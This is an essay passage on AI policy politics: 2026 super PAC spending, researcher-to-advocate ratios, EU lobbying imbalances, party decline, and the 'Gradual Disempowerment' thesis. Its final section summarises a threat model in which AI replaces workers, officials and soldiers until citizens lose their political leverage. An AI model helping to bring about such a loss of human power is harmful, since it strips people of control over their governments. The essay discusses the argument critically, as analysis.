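The side that wanted stricter rules spent more, which a simple reading of Olson would not predict. But households did not fund that spending. Much of the money came from Anthropic, another AI company with its own large stake in the rules. Anthropic may want the same safety tests as the public, but it has no obvious reason to spend money on cutting household electricity bills.

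Leading the Future supports Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another. It also has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network says it raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year.

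Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He lost in June, although Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. But the victory stirred up AI safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

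Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws did better: California's Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel both won House seats with Public First's help. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

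### Why wins and losses don't show what money did

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races, but many were running for safe seats. The network backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and Julia Letlow in Louisiana, both front-runners with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning each and eight with a 30% chance each would expect about 41 winners, or 85%, even if its money changed nothing. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED's reporting in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

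The losses are no easier to interpret. Graham lost in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, and she might have lost by more without the money. According to one reader of the post about political will, Bores lost by four points after expecting to lose by 10 or 15. If so, the attacks on him may have helped him, but such expectations are often wrong, and there is no way to know how he would have done without the advertisements.

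Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and concluded that, on average, campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in an American general election. Voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so advertising can influence their choice more. The networks seem to have reached the same conclusion. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (HR NEWS takes both figures from The Intercept's analysis of official records).

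Money might also work by frightening people who never become targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, said the network wanted to intimidate legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores and dropped a bill would not appear in any count of wins and losses. But winners don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

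### Are there too many researchers?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that people who worry about AI should do less research and more advocacy. It says that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The ratio comes from a 2025 count by the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. He sorted people on staff pages and LinkedIn by job title and split managers' time between the two categories. This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates.

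He left out the ten people on his own group's staff, which was losing its funding. Counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out government employees, technical researchers and researchers in Britain, some of whose work Americans use. He did not publish his list, but he offered to consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it, and said others could easily rebuild it from public information. He had an obvious interest in finding a shortage of advocates, though he was open about his method and his group's failure to get funding.

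The post then applies the American ratio to the whole world, saying that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in AI safety governance are advocates. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) does estimate that about 500 people worldwide do non-technical work, but advocates may be more or less common outside the United States. Both counts also predate the election spending of 2026, so the share of advocates has probably changed.

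Even if the ratio is accurate, it doesn't show what the best ratio would be. If success were proportional to the number of advocates multiplied by the number of researchers, an even split of the same 258 people would do almost 50% better than the present one. But if the quality of a law mattered so much that success were proportional to the number of advocates multiplied by the cube of the number of researchers, three researchers for every advocate would be ideal. Both formulas are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The director compared the present split to a building crew with more surveyors than carpenters. That comparison assumes the surveying is mostly finished, which is doubtful for AI because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers a law would cover.

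The case for more advocacy is stronger where legislators lack basic facts. In December 2024, the same director met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Informing them required no new research. The post also describes how one ControlAI employee persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to make public statements, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

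Yet according to the post, the number of members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40 by mid-2026. If advocates were as scarce as the post claims, something else must have caused much of that increase. AI models improved enormously over those three years, and news coverage grew too.

Experts can also take part without saying what they think. The post describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed an earlier call for limits on AI. The submission named no specific danger because the organisations feared officials would stop reading. That may have been sensible with that audience, but officials can't respond to concerns that nobody raises with them.

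The post's evidence overstated how common such silence is. A search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to look for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The post's author replied that only about nine of those discussed human extinction or disempowerment.

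### Seven meetings to one

*Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the anti-lobbying campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, seven times as many as civil society groups, which had 12. Academics had one. Google alone had ten. The imbalance was smaller in the European Parliament, where industry had two-thirds of the 277 meetings that members registered and civil society had about a tenth.

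A later release by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) puts industry's share in 2023 at 78%, compared with 87% in the original count. It describes its figure as a share of officials, not meetings, so the two figures may measure different things, but industry was far ahead in both.

More advocates would not necessarily close the gap. Climate policy has thousands of campaign groups, and 3,907 non-governmental organisations had observer status at the United Nations climate talks by 2025. Yet research on lobbying across 16 European Commission departments, reported by Euronews (2026), found that 90% of meetings involved corporate interests and 8% involved civil society. The climate commissioner's office was the second most lobbied. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* found that civil society had 16% of the new Commission's meetings on all subjects. Officials decide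 whom to meet, and they may prefer companies because companies have to carry out the rules or can offer investment.

Meetings also don't translate directly into influence. Corporate Europe Observatory blames lobbying for Parliament's decision to stop treating all general-purpose models as high-risk. That is plausible, but some members had opposed the idea from the start, and industry did not get everything it wanted. The AI Act still put binding duties on these models, after a year in which companies had seven times as many meetings as civil society. ChatGPT may have made the subject too prominent for companies to settle by themselves, as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would suggest.

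### Parties without members

Citizens used to reach politicians mostly through parties. In *Ruling the Void* (2013), the political scientist Peter Mair described how that connection had weakened in Europe. Around 1980, nearly 10% of voters in long-established European democracies belonged to a party. By the late 2000s about 5% did, and British parties had lost around two-thirds of their members. Average turnout in western Europe had also fallen, from over 80% before 1990 to about 76% in the 2000s, and those who still voted switched parties more often.

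Mair thought that politicians had withdrawn too. Parties came to depend on public money instead of members' subscriptions, and their leaders spent their careers in government and parliament and had little contact with ordinary members. Without a large membership, parties found it harder to claim that they spoke for anybody. Politicians also handed more decisions to central banks, regulators and the institutions of the European Union. On this account, politicians delegate AI policy to experts partly because they no longer have the standing to decide it themselves, and each decision they delegate gives voters less reason to take part.

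One reply is that people have changed how they participate. In *Democratic Phoenix* (2002), Pippa Norris argued that petitions, boycotts and protests had replaced some of what parties used to do. Mair's trends can also reverse. The British Labour Party grew from about 200,000 members to more than 500,000 within two years of 2015. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest share in over a century. In 2026, American voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centres.

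These are fair objections, but a petition is a poor replacement for a party in some respects. Party members can choose candidates and later check whether they keep their promises, while a person who signs a petition against superintelligence expresses a view but has no further part in deciding what happens. High turnout also doesn't guarantee that parties will work together, since the American turnout of 2020 came with intense hostility between them.

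### When states no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that even citizens who take part in politics may have less influence than before. It argues that states serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in the army. A government that treats people badly enough risks losing all of this. In April 1893, for example, about 200,000 Belgian workers went on strike for the vote. Parliament gave it to all adult men within a week, although it let richer and better-educated men vote more than once.

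If AI did most of the work, a strike like that would stop very little. A government could raise its money from a few AI companies, as some governments now raise it from oil, and could replace officials and soldiers who refused orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without any AI system rebelling or anybody planning a coup. Companies and governments replace people because machines are cheaper or better, and those that hold back fall behind. The companies can then spend their profits on influencing the rules, which makes the change harder to reverse.

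The comparison with oil is less discouraging than it first looks. Michael Ross and other political scientists have found that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found little sign that oil makes countries less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. A country that keeps strong elections while AI spreads might also stay democratic.

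Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work and they cost the state a lot of money, yet politicians treat them carefully because they vote in large numbers. Older Americans forced Congress to repeal the catastrophic illness law in the 1980s without threatening a strike. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers on whom the state still depends, many of whom are their children. If nobody's work were necessary, votes would count only as long as the people in charge of the machines chose to honour them.

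The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly everyone. If a state still needed a few thousand people to keep its power stations or its army running, those people could refuse to work, though they might bargain only for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues may be wrong about how far AI will replace people. But if they are even partly right, people who plan to get involved in politics after AI has taken their jobs will have less to bargain with than they do now.
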